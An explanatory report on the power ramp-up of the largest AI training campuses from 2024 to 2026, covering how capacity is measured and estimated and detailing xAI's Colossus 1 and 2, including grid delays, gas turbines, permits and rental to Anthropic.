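# How fast the largest AI training campuses ramped up their power, 2024–2026

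## What counts as a campus's power, and how outsiders measure it

An AI data-center campus is a group of buildings that hold the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI models. The largest American campuses now need as much electricity as a mid-sized city. A few companies built them between 2024 and 2026: xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, and OpenAI with its supplier Oracle. The supply of electricity did much to determine how fast they could build. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) rank electricity as a tighter limit on AI data centers than the supply of chips.

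A megawatt (MW) is enough power for roughly a thousand American homes, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. How long a campus takes to reach hundreds of megawatts after it first switches on depends on which megawatts one counts, and outsiders can seldom see metered data. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that even energy analysts and grid operators lack consumption data for individual facilities.

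Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI campuses from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one campus if they are close together, generally within about 10 km, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. In late 2026 it tracked 99 campuses. It estimates that they hold a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%.

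### Announced, permitted, installed, operating

A campus can have several different capacities at once: the capacity its owner has announced, the capacity regulators have permitted, the capacity of the installed equipment, and the capacity that can run computers, which is usually the smallest. Reports often use them interchangeably. On January 18, 2026, Musk announced the launch of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis campus, as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only about 350 MW of cooling there.

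ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, groups the large electricity users in its queue by how close they are to operating. In April 2026, the queue had 321 GW of applications with no studies submitted, 93.7 GW under review and 22 GW with their study requirements met (ERCOT, 2026). Another 3.2 GW had approval to switch on but were not running, and 5.9 GW, just over 1% of the total, were running. By June the queue had grown to about 474 GW, and ERCOT attributed about 90% of that to data centers.

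Even the 5.9 GW figure overstates how much power the running sites draw, because ERCOT adds up the highest load it has ever recorded from each one. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2026) gives a stricter count for June. Users with approval to switch on could draw 8,926 MW, and their individual peaks that month added up to 3,966 MW, or 44% of what they could draw.

### IT power, facility power and draw

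IT power is the electrical capacity that servers, network equipment and storage need. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is the amount a utility or power plant must supply. Peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load.

Companies usually advertise their average PUE over a year, which is lower than the peak ratio because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates 1.145 for American facilities serving AI in 2024. Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 at hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a site. Meta's engineers planned for a lower ratio of 1.11, allotting 2.7 MW of each 3 MW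 switchboard to computing and 0.3 MW to cooling. Ardestani and colleagues report that cooling sometimes needed more than its allotment for short periods in summer.

Then there is draw. Capacity is the power a site is equipped to use, and draw is what it uses at a given moment. Epoch AI puts average draw at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. (The same page describes Colossus 2 as "drawing" 1,246 MW, which is a capacity figure. The slip is easy to make.) For a campus with 800 MW of IT power, the conversions run as follows:

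| | Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 800 MW | 800 MW |
| Facility power | 960 MW | 1,120 MW |
| Average draw at 60% | 576 MW | 672 MW |
| Average draw at 80% | 768 MW | 896 MW |

Both 576 MW and 1,120 MW are defensible figures for this campus's power. A site with 1 GW of facility power has about 714 to 833 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave facility power, while its current rankings use IT power, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. A planned OpenAI site in New Mexico is listed at 1,750 MW in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* and at 2.2 GW in its survey of OpenAI's sites. The gap is about what cooling and losses would account for.

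Some companies report an even smaller quantity. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets that as the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for network switches and other equipment outside them, for a total of 239 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the cluster would need about 335 MW from its power plant. For Nvidia's recent systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the bare chips by 1.53 to get server power, then by 1.14 to get IT power, and then by 1.4 to get facility power. The product is 2.44, so the chips account for about 41% of facility power.

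Epoch AI's 60–80% range for average draw may be too high at the top. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a 10 MW data center running training and fine-tuning jobs, which peaked at 7.3 MW, or 73% of its design rating, with every machine busy. If the big campuses resemble that one, they cannot average 80%. Smith and colleagues use a lower figure of about 50%, but theirs is a share of the capacity that data centers request from the grid, which includes spare margin, and they say the number is poorly documented. Operators still pay for the capacity they don't use, because they typically contract with utilities for the highest demand the facility could in theory reach (*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

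Power draw also depends on whether servers are training models or running finished ones for users, which is called inference. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers use an average of 80% of their computing capability over the year when training. For inference, they assume 20% by 2030, because operators size those systems for the busiest hours.

"Training campus" is a loose label. It reflects what the builders planned and is a poor guide to how the chips are being used at a given time. Few large campuses only train models or only run them, and Meta's engineers describe their cluster as usable for both. Owners can also split a site among many jobs or rent it out. In May 2026, Anthropic signed for all of the computing capacity at xAI's first Memphis campus, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

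### From cleared land to full load

Builders follow roughly the same order everywhere, though they overlap the steps and repeat most of them for each building. Crews clear the land and put up the shell, which is the structure and its roof. Alongside it they build a substation, which lowers high-voltage power to a voltage the site can use. At energization, electricity reaches the building's equipment for the first time. Technicians install racks of servers and wire them into a network. During commissioning, engineers then test the power, cooling and communications before they raise the load. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, suggests repeating some of these tests as each new part of a site goes live, since a buildout can last months or years.

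A finished building may draw much less than its full power. In March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at OpenAI's Abilene site seemed complete to Epoch AI's analysts, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. The analysts counted two buildings as operational.

First power is the earliest date on which a campus runs computing hardware on live electricity, from any source. The ramp rate is the capacity it adds per month after that date, in megawatts of IT power. (Grid engineers use the same term for something else, changes in load within seconds or minutes.) The ramp rate is therefore measured from a much later date than the start of construction, which is where Epoch AI's November 2025 figure of 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of facility power begins.

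The electricity for first power can come from several kinds of supply:

- A grid connection brings power from distant plants over the utility's lines and through the campus substation.
- Behind-the-meter generation is power made on or next to the site and used there without passing through the public grid.
- A simple-cycle turbine burns gas and discards its exhaust heat, so it is quick to install and wastes fuel.
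- A combined-cycle plant also makes electricity from the exhaust heat, which makes it efficient and slow to build.
- A reciprocating gas engine turns a generator with pistons, and operators install many small ones side by side.
- A fuel cell makes electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it.
- A battery installation generates nothing, but stores power and releases it when load jumps or supply dips.
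- Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the main supply fails.

Stopgap power is whatever generation or storage a campus runs on before its permanent supply is ready.

Companies define "operational" differently. Epoch AI notes that some date it from a site's first operational power draw and others from the day a computing cluster comes online. In NERC's guideline, the operations stage begins when a facility first takes power from the grid, so a campus running on its own gas turbines could train models for months before reaching that stage.

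### Estimating megawatts from outside

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment on a site limits how much computing the site can hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts there. Analysts obtain satellite images, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less, identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of a unit into cooling capacity. Two formulas finish the job:

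IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same units must also remove. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

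The method depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans visible from above, so estimates for them must rest on other evidence.

Outsiders can also estimate a campus's power from its permits. Data centers need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the number and size of the generators. Owners often size this backup to carry the whole site at peak, in which case the generators' combined capacity approximates facility power. At the largest AI sites, however, backup increasingly covers much less than peak power. Permits for gas turbines can be used in the same way. All these permits describe plans,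 which can change.

Chip counts give the most trustworthy estimate when a company discloses them. Analysts multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. Meta's paper allows a rough check because it describes a 150 MW data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, rated at up to 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI's multipliers give about 174 MW of IT power for that many chips, which is 16% too high if the 150 MW refers to IT power. One likely reason is that Meta's engineers found they got the most computing out of the site by capping each chip at 80% of its maximum power and fitting in more chips.

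*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates based on the manufacturer's rated power differed from the measured draw of training jobs by 27–37%.

Epoch AI also estimates the number of chips from IT power when a site's chips are unknown. It infers the chip type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. One H100e is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sites can rank differently by H100e than by megawatts. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more IT power than Abilene but fewer H100e.

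Epoch AI compares several sources where it can. Its six sources for Abilene gave 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Across all sites, it expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 800 MW, that range is 571 to 1,120 MW. The cooling model's estimates were closer in known cases, at 77–118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI tuned the model on those same cases, so the wider margin is safer to use.

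The dates are also uncertain. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days unless clouds block the view, and high-resolution ones arrive only occasionally. By default, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after analysts see its completed roof, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both before counting the building as operational.

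Outsiders' estimates of when a campus will reach a given power level can be off by months. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group then moved the site's next step from April 1 to late May, and the last two buildings from July to November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* separates such revisions from real construction progress, a distinction that matters when plotting a ramp. Abilene's listed IT power rose from 421 to 824 MW between October 28 and November 1, 2026, but roughly half of that increase was a revision of the earlier estimate.

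Errors in megawatts and errors in dates distort a ramp rate differently. If the cooling model overestimates a campus's power by 20%, it probably overestimates every similar building there by the same percentage, so the megawatts added per month are wrong but the pattern of growth is still right. A wrong date distorts the rate most when the ramp was fast. A campus that adds 400 MW in four months has a ramp rate of 100 MW a month, but if first power came two months earlier, the rate is about 67 MW a month.

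## Colossus 1 in Memphis: a factory converted in 122 days

xAI built its first big campus inside a building that was already standing. The appliance maker Electrolux closed its factory in southwest Memphis in 2022, leaving 750,000 square feet (about 70,000 square meters) of empty floor in an industrial park near the Mississippi River. By moving in, xAI avoided having to clear land and put up a shell. The company was in a hurry. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a firm that tracks energy projects, utilities had quoted Musk's team waits of years for the power to run a first cluster.

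The factory also came with utility connections. *xAi Project Quick Facts*, from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), lists a 16-inch gas main, a 20-inch water main with spare capacity, and the substation next door that had served Electrolux. A 1.1 GW gas plant is across the street, according to Lockwood's online notes on the cluster. It belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW. Being close to the plant was of limited help, because a power plant feeds the high-voltage grid and a customer can take only what its own substation and lines can carry.

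In the summer of 2024, the grid supplied the site with 8 MW, Data Center Dynamics reported. xAI planned to install 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips there. Dylan Patel, head of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the site was drawing 7 MW, enough for around 4,000 of them, and at first concluded that Musk could not be running the cluster. Patel then found 14 mobile gas generators in satellite images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's new world's fastest AI data center*. The generators, from the rental company VoltaGrid, were rated at 2.5 MW each, which brought the total with the grid supply to 43 MW. At Patel's ratio of power to chips, that would run about 25,000 chips, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for August 11.

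MLGW planned to raise the grid supply in two steps. New circuit breakers at the old Electrolux substation would bring it to 50 MW. A new substation, along with $1.7 million of work on a high-voltage line, would bring the total to 150 MW. xAI offered to build the new substation itself for $24 million, and MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, said the company believed it could do so faster and more cheaply than the utility. According to Data Center Dynamics, MLGW would pay xAI back through monthly rebates and then own the substation. Opponents called the arrangement a subsidy from ordinary customers. In its *Correspondence to TVA* (2024), MLGW denied giving xAI any subsidy and said the company would pay the same rates as similar customers.

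### The switch-on date and the full-power date

The cluster went live on July 22, 2024, which is the best available date for first power. On September 2, Musk announced that xAI had brought the full 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," Musk wrote, in a post that Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reproduced. Counting back 122 days gives a start in the first days of May. Epoch AI's satellite images show a new road on the site on April 24, so the count is roughly right for the conversion of the building. (Another figure in circulation, 19 days, must refer to a shorter stage, presumably the installation of the computers.)

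It is doubtful that xAI could run all 100,000 chips on September 2. Epoch AI puts the chips' IT power at 139 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would have needed about 195 MW at full load. Outsiders could identify about 101 MW of supply: at most 50 MW from the grid, 35 MW from the VoltaGrid units, and at least one 16 MW turbine that Lockwood lists for that month. That would run about 52,000 chips at full load. xAI may have had more turbines that nobody had yet counted.

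All 100,000 chips first ran at the same time in late September, according to unnamed people cited in Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*. If they are right, the time from start to a fully working cluster was closer to 145 days than 122. Earlier in September, The Information had reported doubts that anyone could yet network so many chips into a single machine, so electricity may not have been the only obstacle.

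3DTested's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked* gives a later date, on the grounds that TVA's approval of 150 MW in November 2024 let all the chips run together. The approval can't have done that, because it brought no new electricity to the site for another six months. The chips that ran at Colossus 1 that winter were powered mostly by gas burned next to the building.

Sources also disagree about when xAI added the second 100,000 chips. xAI took 92 more days to double the cluster, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*, which would put the doubling in early December 2024. Epoch AI dates it to February 17, 2025, about when Musk gave the total and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The dates may differ by 76 days because the earlier one counts installed chips and the later one counts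 only chips known to be working.

Epoch AI's record of the site runs as follows, with facility power worked out at the same peak PUE of 1.4:

| Date | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Peak facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | 49 MW |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 195 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 389 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 476 MW |
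| September 17, 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | 375 MW |
| November 7, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 476 MW |

The July 2025 increase came from 30,000 newer Nvidia B200 chips. They added 76,000 H100e for 62 MW of IT power, or about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, compared with roughly 720 for the older chips. The September 2025 dip occurred because Epoch AI lowered its estimate while xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers. By February 2026 the towers did all the cooling.

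Colossus 1 added 340 MW of IT power in the year from July 22, 2024, an average of 28 MW a month. Growth was fastest at the start. If Musk's date is right, the first 139 MW took six weeks, a rate of about 100 MW a month. If the cluster was complete only in late September, the rate was about 65 MW a month. The next 139 MW were added at 25 MW a month by Epoch AI's dates, or 46 MW a month by the 92-day claim, and the last 62 MW at 12 MW a month. Epoch AI ranks the site as the world's largest by computing capacity from September 2024, when it overtook a Google campus in Nebraska, until June 2025, when Amazon's New Carlisle campus passed it.

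### Eight months without the new substation

TVA's board has to approve any load above 100 MW, the Memphis Flyer reported, so the 150 MW request needed a vote. Four local environmental and community groups wrote to the board in July 2024 to oppose it. They said xAI was demanding the power by the end of that year and would take 5% of MLGW's daily load (Memphis coalition, 2024). Their best evidence was that TVA had proposed a new gas plant in Memphis in October 2023, before xAI arrived, partly because western Tennessee needed more resources to keep voltages within limits. The groups also pointed to the winter storm of December 2022, when TVA resorted to rolling blackouts and some Memphis families lost power for hours in the cold.

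MLGW replied in August that its studies showed it could distribute 150 MW without harming its grid. This answered only part of the objection, which was mainly about whether TVA had enough generation and transmission in the region. MLGW did urge TVA to make approval conditional on xAI cutting its power use when supplies were tight.

TVA's board approved the request for 150 MW on November 7, 2024. Chief executive Jeff Lyash said TVA has an obligation to serve, so "our answer will always be yes, but it can be ...". xAI committed to installing batteries and to showing, once the facility was complete, that it could reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'* described the vote as the last major regulatory hurdle.

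The physical work took longer. On January 7, 2025, McGowen told the city council that MLGW was still working on xAI's first 150 MW. This meant finishing a substation and running a transmission line to the site (Mathews, 2025, *xAI could have power problems in Memphis*). MLGW was also still reviewing xAI's request for a second 150 MW, and McGowen could not say "when or if that load will come online". A month earlier, an xAI executive had announced plans to expand Colossus to a million chips. McGowen responded that xAI had given the utility no formal details to study, and that the limit on what Memphis could supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem" (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty*).

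The new substation, number 63, began supplying 150 MW on May 1, 2025, four months after xAI had wanted it and eight months after Musk announced the cluster. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) also announced 150 MW of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, to carry the site through outages and TVA's requests to cut load. The batteries only store power, so their 150 MW does not add to the 150 MW supplied by the grid.

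The Chamber said the site had reached "full operational capability for Phase I", meaning the first 100,000 chips. That is fair as a description of average use, since if those chips need 195 MW at peak and average 60–80% of that, they draw 117–156 MW, close to what substation 63 can deliver. But by then the building held 200,000 chips. The Chamber said about half of the operating turbines would therefore stay on for the second phase until substation 22 connected to the grid in the fall of 2025, and would then serve only as backup.

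Epoch AI's images give a rough delivery date for substation number 22, which Epoch AI calls the third substation, apparently counting the old Electrolux one as the first. On September 17, 2025, it looked finished, but no connection to the building was visible. Construction was still under way in its yard on October 19. The next conclusive image, from February 11, 2026, shows red cables running from the substation to the building. xAI could have connected it on schedule or as late as seven weeks into the winter. Epoch AI based the November 7 date for the return to 340 MW on the announced schedule, so that date is less certain than it looks in the table.

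Cleanview also concluded from satellite images that the second new substation was complete, which would bring the grid supply to 300 MW. In May 2026 it counted 12 turbines still on the site, with a total capacity of about 198 MW. Together, the grid and turbines would supply about 498 MW, just above the 476 MW the site would need at peak. On these figures, the site would need the turbines to meet peak demand, whereas the Chamber had forecast that they would be only a backup. The new cooling towers may have lowered the peak PUE, since towers usually use less electricity than air-cooled chillers, but even at a PUE of 1.2 the site would need 408 MW at peak, more than the grid's 300 MW.

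### Fifteen turbines on the permit, 35 in the photographs

The gas turbines that powered Colossus 1 through its first year had no air permits. xAI sought a permit for 15, but aerial photographs in the spring of 2025 showed 35. Together they could generate up to 421 MW (De Chant, 2025, *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*). That would have covered the 389 MW that the doubled cluster needed at peak. In April, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group representing the opponents, released thermal images that showed more than 30 of the turbines running (Floodlight, *'A different set of rules'*).

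The legal dispute was over whether a turbine on a trailer counts as temporary. Officials in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, said the turbines needed no permit, and xAI ran them under a 364-day exemption. Opponents answered that long-standing federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy did require permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) called the installation of all 35 unlawful. The permit mattered in practice because gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and Memphis already failed the federal standard for ozone, smog's main ingredient. The nearest neighborhoods are historically Black and have long had polluted air. A permit would have brought pollution controls and a public review before the turbines started.

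The county health department issued the permit on July 2, 2025, a little over a year after the first mobile generators arrived. It covers 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines, each fitted with a catalytic system that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. At about 16.5 MW each, they can supply roughly 250 MW in total. The department said that xAI had met all applicable environmental rules, the Tri-State Defender reported. Opponents replied that the permit left out turbines that were still on the site. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that a thermal image from July 1 showed 24 turbines there.

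Two weeks later the law center appealed on behalf of the civil-rights group NAACP and the local organization Young, Gifted & Green. According to the NAACP (2025), the appeal challenged both the permit and the county's handling of the turbines that had run without one. xAI and the health department asked the county's air pollution control board to dismiss the appeal. In December 2025 the board upheld the permit six to one, after a meeting that hundreds of people attended, the Tri-State Defender reported. The ruling let xAI keep the 15 turbines.

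If xAI had waited for each permit and run only on grid power until July 2025, it could have powered far fewer chips. At about 1.95 kW of facility power per chip, the 50 MW from the upgraded Electrolux substation would have supported around 26,000 chips at full load, and the 150 MW available from May 2025 around 77,000. xAI instead had 100,000 chips running by the fall of 2024 and 200,000 by the following February. The empty factory saved construction time, but most of xAI's lead came from the unpermitted turbines.

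### Rented to Anthropic

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and then rented Colossus 1 to a competitor, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at the site, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Colossus 1 was the first part of a contract that covers roughly 325,000 chips there and at Colossus 2, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

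According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, as quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramps up. The 35 months at the full rate total about $44 billion, and the full monthly fee works out to about $3,850 per chip. One year at that rate comes to $15 billion, more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 cost to build, but the fee also covers about 100,000 chips at the other campus.

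Either side can end the agreement early on 90 days' notice, and according to Measured AI this right begins after the first three months. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June 1, 2026. By then, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

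## Colossus 2: a gigawatt on gas turbines before the grid connection

xAI began its second campus while the first was still waiting for a substation. In March 2025 the company bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The building stands on Tulane Road, just north of the Mississippi line, and dates from 2023, so xAI again had a finished shell to move into. Epoch AI's satellite images show crews clearing land beside it from February 28.

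xAI again lacked the electricity it needed. Cleanview reports that in May 2025 the Memphis utility, MLGW, was studying supplies of 260 MW to 1.1 GW for the site, and xAI had not yet submitted a final request. Without waiting for the result, xAI acquired an old power-plant site across the state line, installed trailer-mounted gas turbines there, and ran the campus with almost no grid power for about 13 months.

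### The steps from 239 MW to 1,246 MW

First power probably came between early September and mid-October 2025. Bisnow, citing SemiAnalysis, reported 200 MW up and running six months after the purchase. Epoch AI's image of September 8 shows 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of computing, but the gas turbines were not yet fully connected. The 200 MW therefore looks like cooling capacity. By October 19 the turbines appeared connected, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster of about 110,000 chips to that image. (Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) gives January 2026 as the opening date, which is when Musk announced the launch.)

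| Date | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power | Ramp rate since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | – |
| April 6, 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 45 MW a month |
| June 15, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 198 MW a month |
| November 30, 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 54 MW a month |

The evidence for the first three steps is good. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists 110,000 chips for the first, another 110,000 for the second, and at least 220,000 more for the third. Epoch AI checked the June step against the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines, which could support about 900 MW. The dates are less certain, because most of them are the dates of satellite images. If the second cluster started some weeks before April 6, the spring ramp was slower than 198 MW a month and the winter ramp was faster. From October to June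 the campus added 707 MW, or about 90 MW a month, compared with an average of 28 MW a month for Colossus 1 over its first year.

Mississippi's turbine records support the doubts about Musk's gigawatt announcement of January 2026. By the middle of that month, xAI had 27 turbines with an expected output of 505 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is enough for 361 MW of IT power, close to the 350 MW of cooling in the satellite images. The campus passed 1 GW of facility power between April and June, three to five months after the announcement, and 1 GW of IT power between June and the end of November.

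The claimed number of chips was also premature. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, the gigawatt claim assumed 550,000 chips. SpaceX's filing accounts for about 440,000 by June. At the same computing capacity per chip, Epoch AI's latest figure corresponds to about 584,000.

On November 6, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus. By November 30, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 in first place, but gave no reason for the change. It had probably begun to count part of a third building. In August, it had forecast that building 3 would add 585 MW and 712,000 H100e by late February 2027. The November increase was 300 MW and 363,000 H100e, 51% of the forecast in both cases.

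A revision to the older buildings' estimates is less likely, since those come from the company's own chip counts, though it is possible because the filing's last figure is a minimum. If the increase is real growth, half of building 3 arrived about three months early, but the chips could have started at any time after the end of June. The 54 MW a month in the table is an average, and nobody outside the company knows the actual pace over that period.

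Matching Epoch AI's numbered buildings to xAI's names takes some guesswork. The Tulane Road warehouse is Macrohard. Macrohardrr is an 810,000-square-foot former logistics warehouse on Stateline Road in Southaven, Mississippi. In late July 2026 Musk announced Minihard, a Memphis building with the same chip capacity as Macrohardrr, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

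Building 3 is probably Minihard. Epoch AI saw building 3's roof half finished in mid-June, and *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) says that SemiAnalysis told its customers on June 23 about a new building at Colossus 2, now called Minihard. The paper puts Minihard's construction time at about five months, which fits a partial opening in November. Macrohardrr can't be building 3, because that warehouse already had a roof, but it may be building 2. Both warehouses are at the state line, so Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb would place them in one campus.

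xAI has also bought a plot just south of the line, nicknamed the Gun Range, where Knuhtsen and colleagues expect construction to take about four months. Epoch AI's projection for the whole campus, 1,531 MW in 2027, has not changed since August, when it covered three buildings, so the Gun Range would probably come on top.

### Gas burned in Mississippi, electricity used in Tennessee

The power plant is at 2875 Stanton Road in Southaven, on the site of a former Duke Energy plant. SemiAnalysis reported that xAI acquired the site in mid-2025, and SpaceX now owns it through a subsidiary, MZX Tech. Medium-voltage lines carry electricity from the gas turbines across the state line to the data center and its batteries.

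SemiAnalysis attributed the turbines' location to politics. Colossus 1's turbines had met strong opposition in Memphis, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber said the new campus would have no turbines in the city. Placing them in Mississippi complied with the wording of that statement and put them under a different regulator. Epoch AI also suggests that xAI wanted faster approval. The site had physical advantages too. According to Cleanview, only a small domestic gas line serves the data center, while the old plant site still had high-voltage lines running to a TVA gas plant nearby.

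Some of the turbines in Southaven may have come from Colossus 1. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that the temporary turbines at Colossus 1 disappeared around the time similar ones appeared in Southaven.

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), an agreement between MZX Tech and the state, contains the fullest record of the fleet. Its appendix lists every temporary turbine with its rated capacity, expected output, arrival date and retirement date. The 27 turbines xAI acknowledged in January 2026 match the list, but the state environmental regulator's later counts lagged behind it. The regulator counted 46 turbines in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, while the list shows 58 on site by May 9. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

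In under seven weeks, between March 24 and May 9, xAI brought in 31 turbines with a combined rating of 885 MW.

By July 15 the 69 turbines had a combined rating of about 1,775 MW. The expected output adds up to 1,702 MW, and that assumes air at 59°F (15°C). Gas turbines produce less in hot air, so the summer figure for Memphis would be lower. Set against the needs of the computers, with facility power again worked out at a peak PUE of 1.4, the fleet grew as follows:

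| Date | Peak facility power | Temporary turbines | Expected turbine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 335 MW | 18 | 364 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 686 MW | 37 | 805 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 1,324 MW | 60 | 1,432 MW |
| November 30, 2026 | 1,744 MW | 58 | 1,429 MW |

At each of the first three dates, expected output was 8% to 17% above what the campus would need at full load. This suggests that xAI brought in generation in step with the chips and kept little in reserve. In June the margin was 108 MW, less than the output of four of the larger turbines. Average draw is a different matter. At 60–80% of capacity, the campus would have used 795 to 1,060 MW, which left room for a dozen turbines to be idle or under repair. (An arrival date is also not a start date, so the true margin may have been thinner for a few weeks at a time.)

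By the end of November, just as the grid connection arrived, the temporary turbines could no longer cover the campus's peak demand. The November row assumes that xAI retired 11 of them in August, as it had agreed. The remaining 58 could meet average demand, but they fell 315 MW short of what the campus would need with every chip at full load. xAI could have covered the shortfall with permanent turbines (the state reported at least 27 under construction in July) or, during short peaks, with batteries.

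### What xAI spent on turbines and batteries

xAI rented turbines at first. Cleanview identifies Solaris Energy Infrastructure as its main rental partner, with about 1,140 MW committed, or two-thirds of Solaris's order book. SpaceX then began buying turbines. According to its stock-market filing, it signed agreements in the first quarter of 2026 for $925 million of turbines through 2029. On April 30 it agreed to acquire mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Musk has also confirmed an order for five much larger gas turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan, with a total capacity of 1,900 MW.

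The two purchases in the filing total about $2.9 billion, or 8% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates the campus had cost by June. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt each year. At that rate, 240 to 290 MW would bring in as much revenue in a year as the turbines cost.

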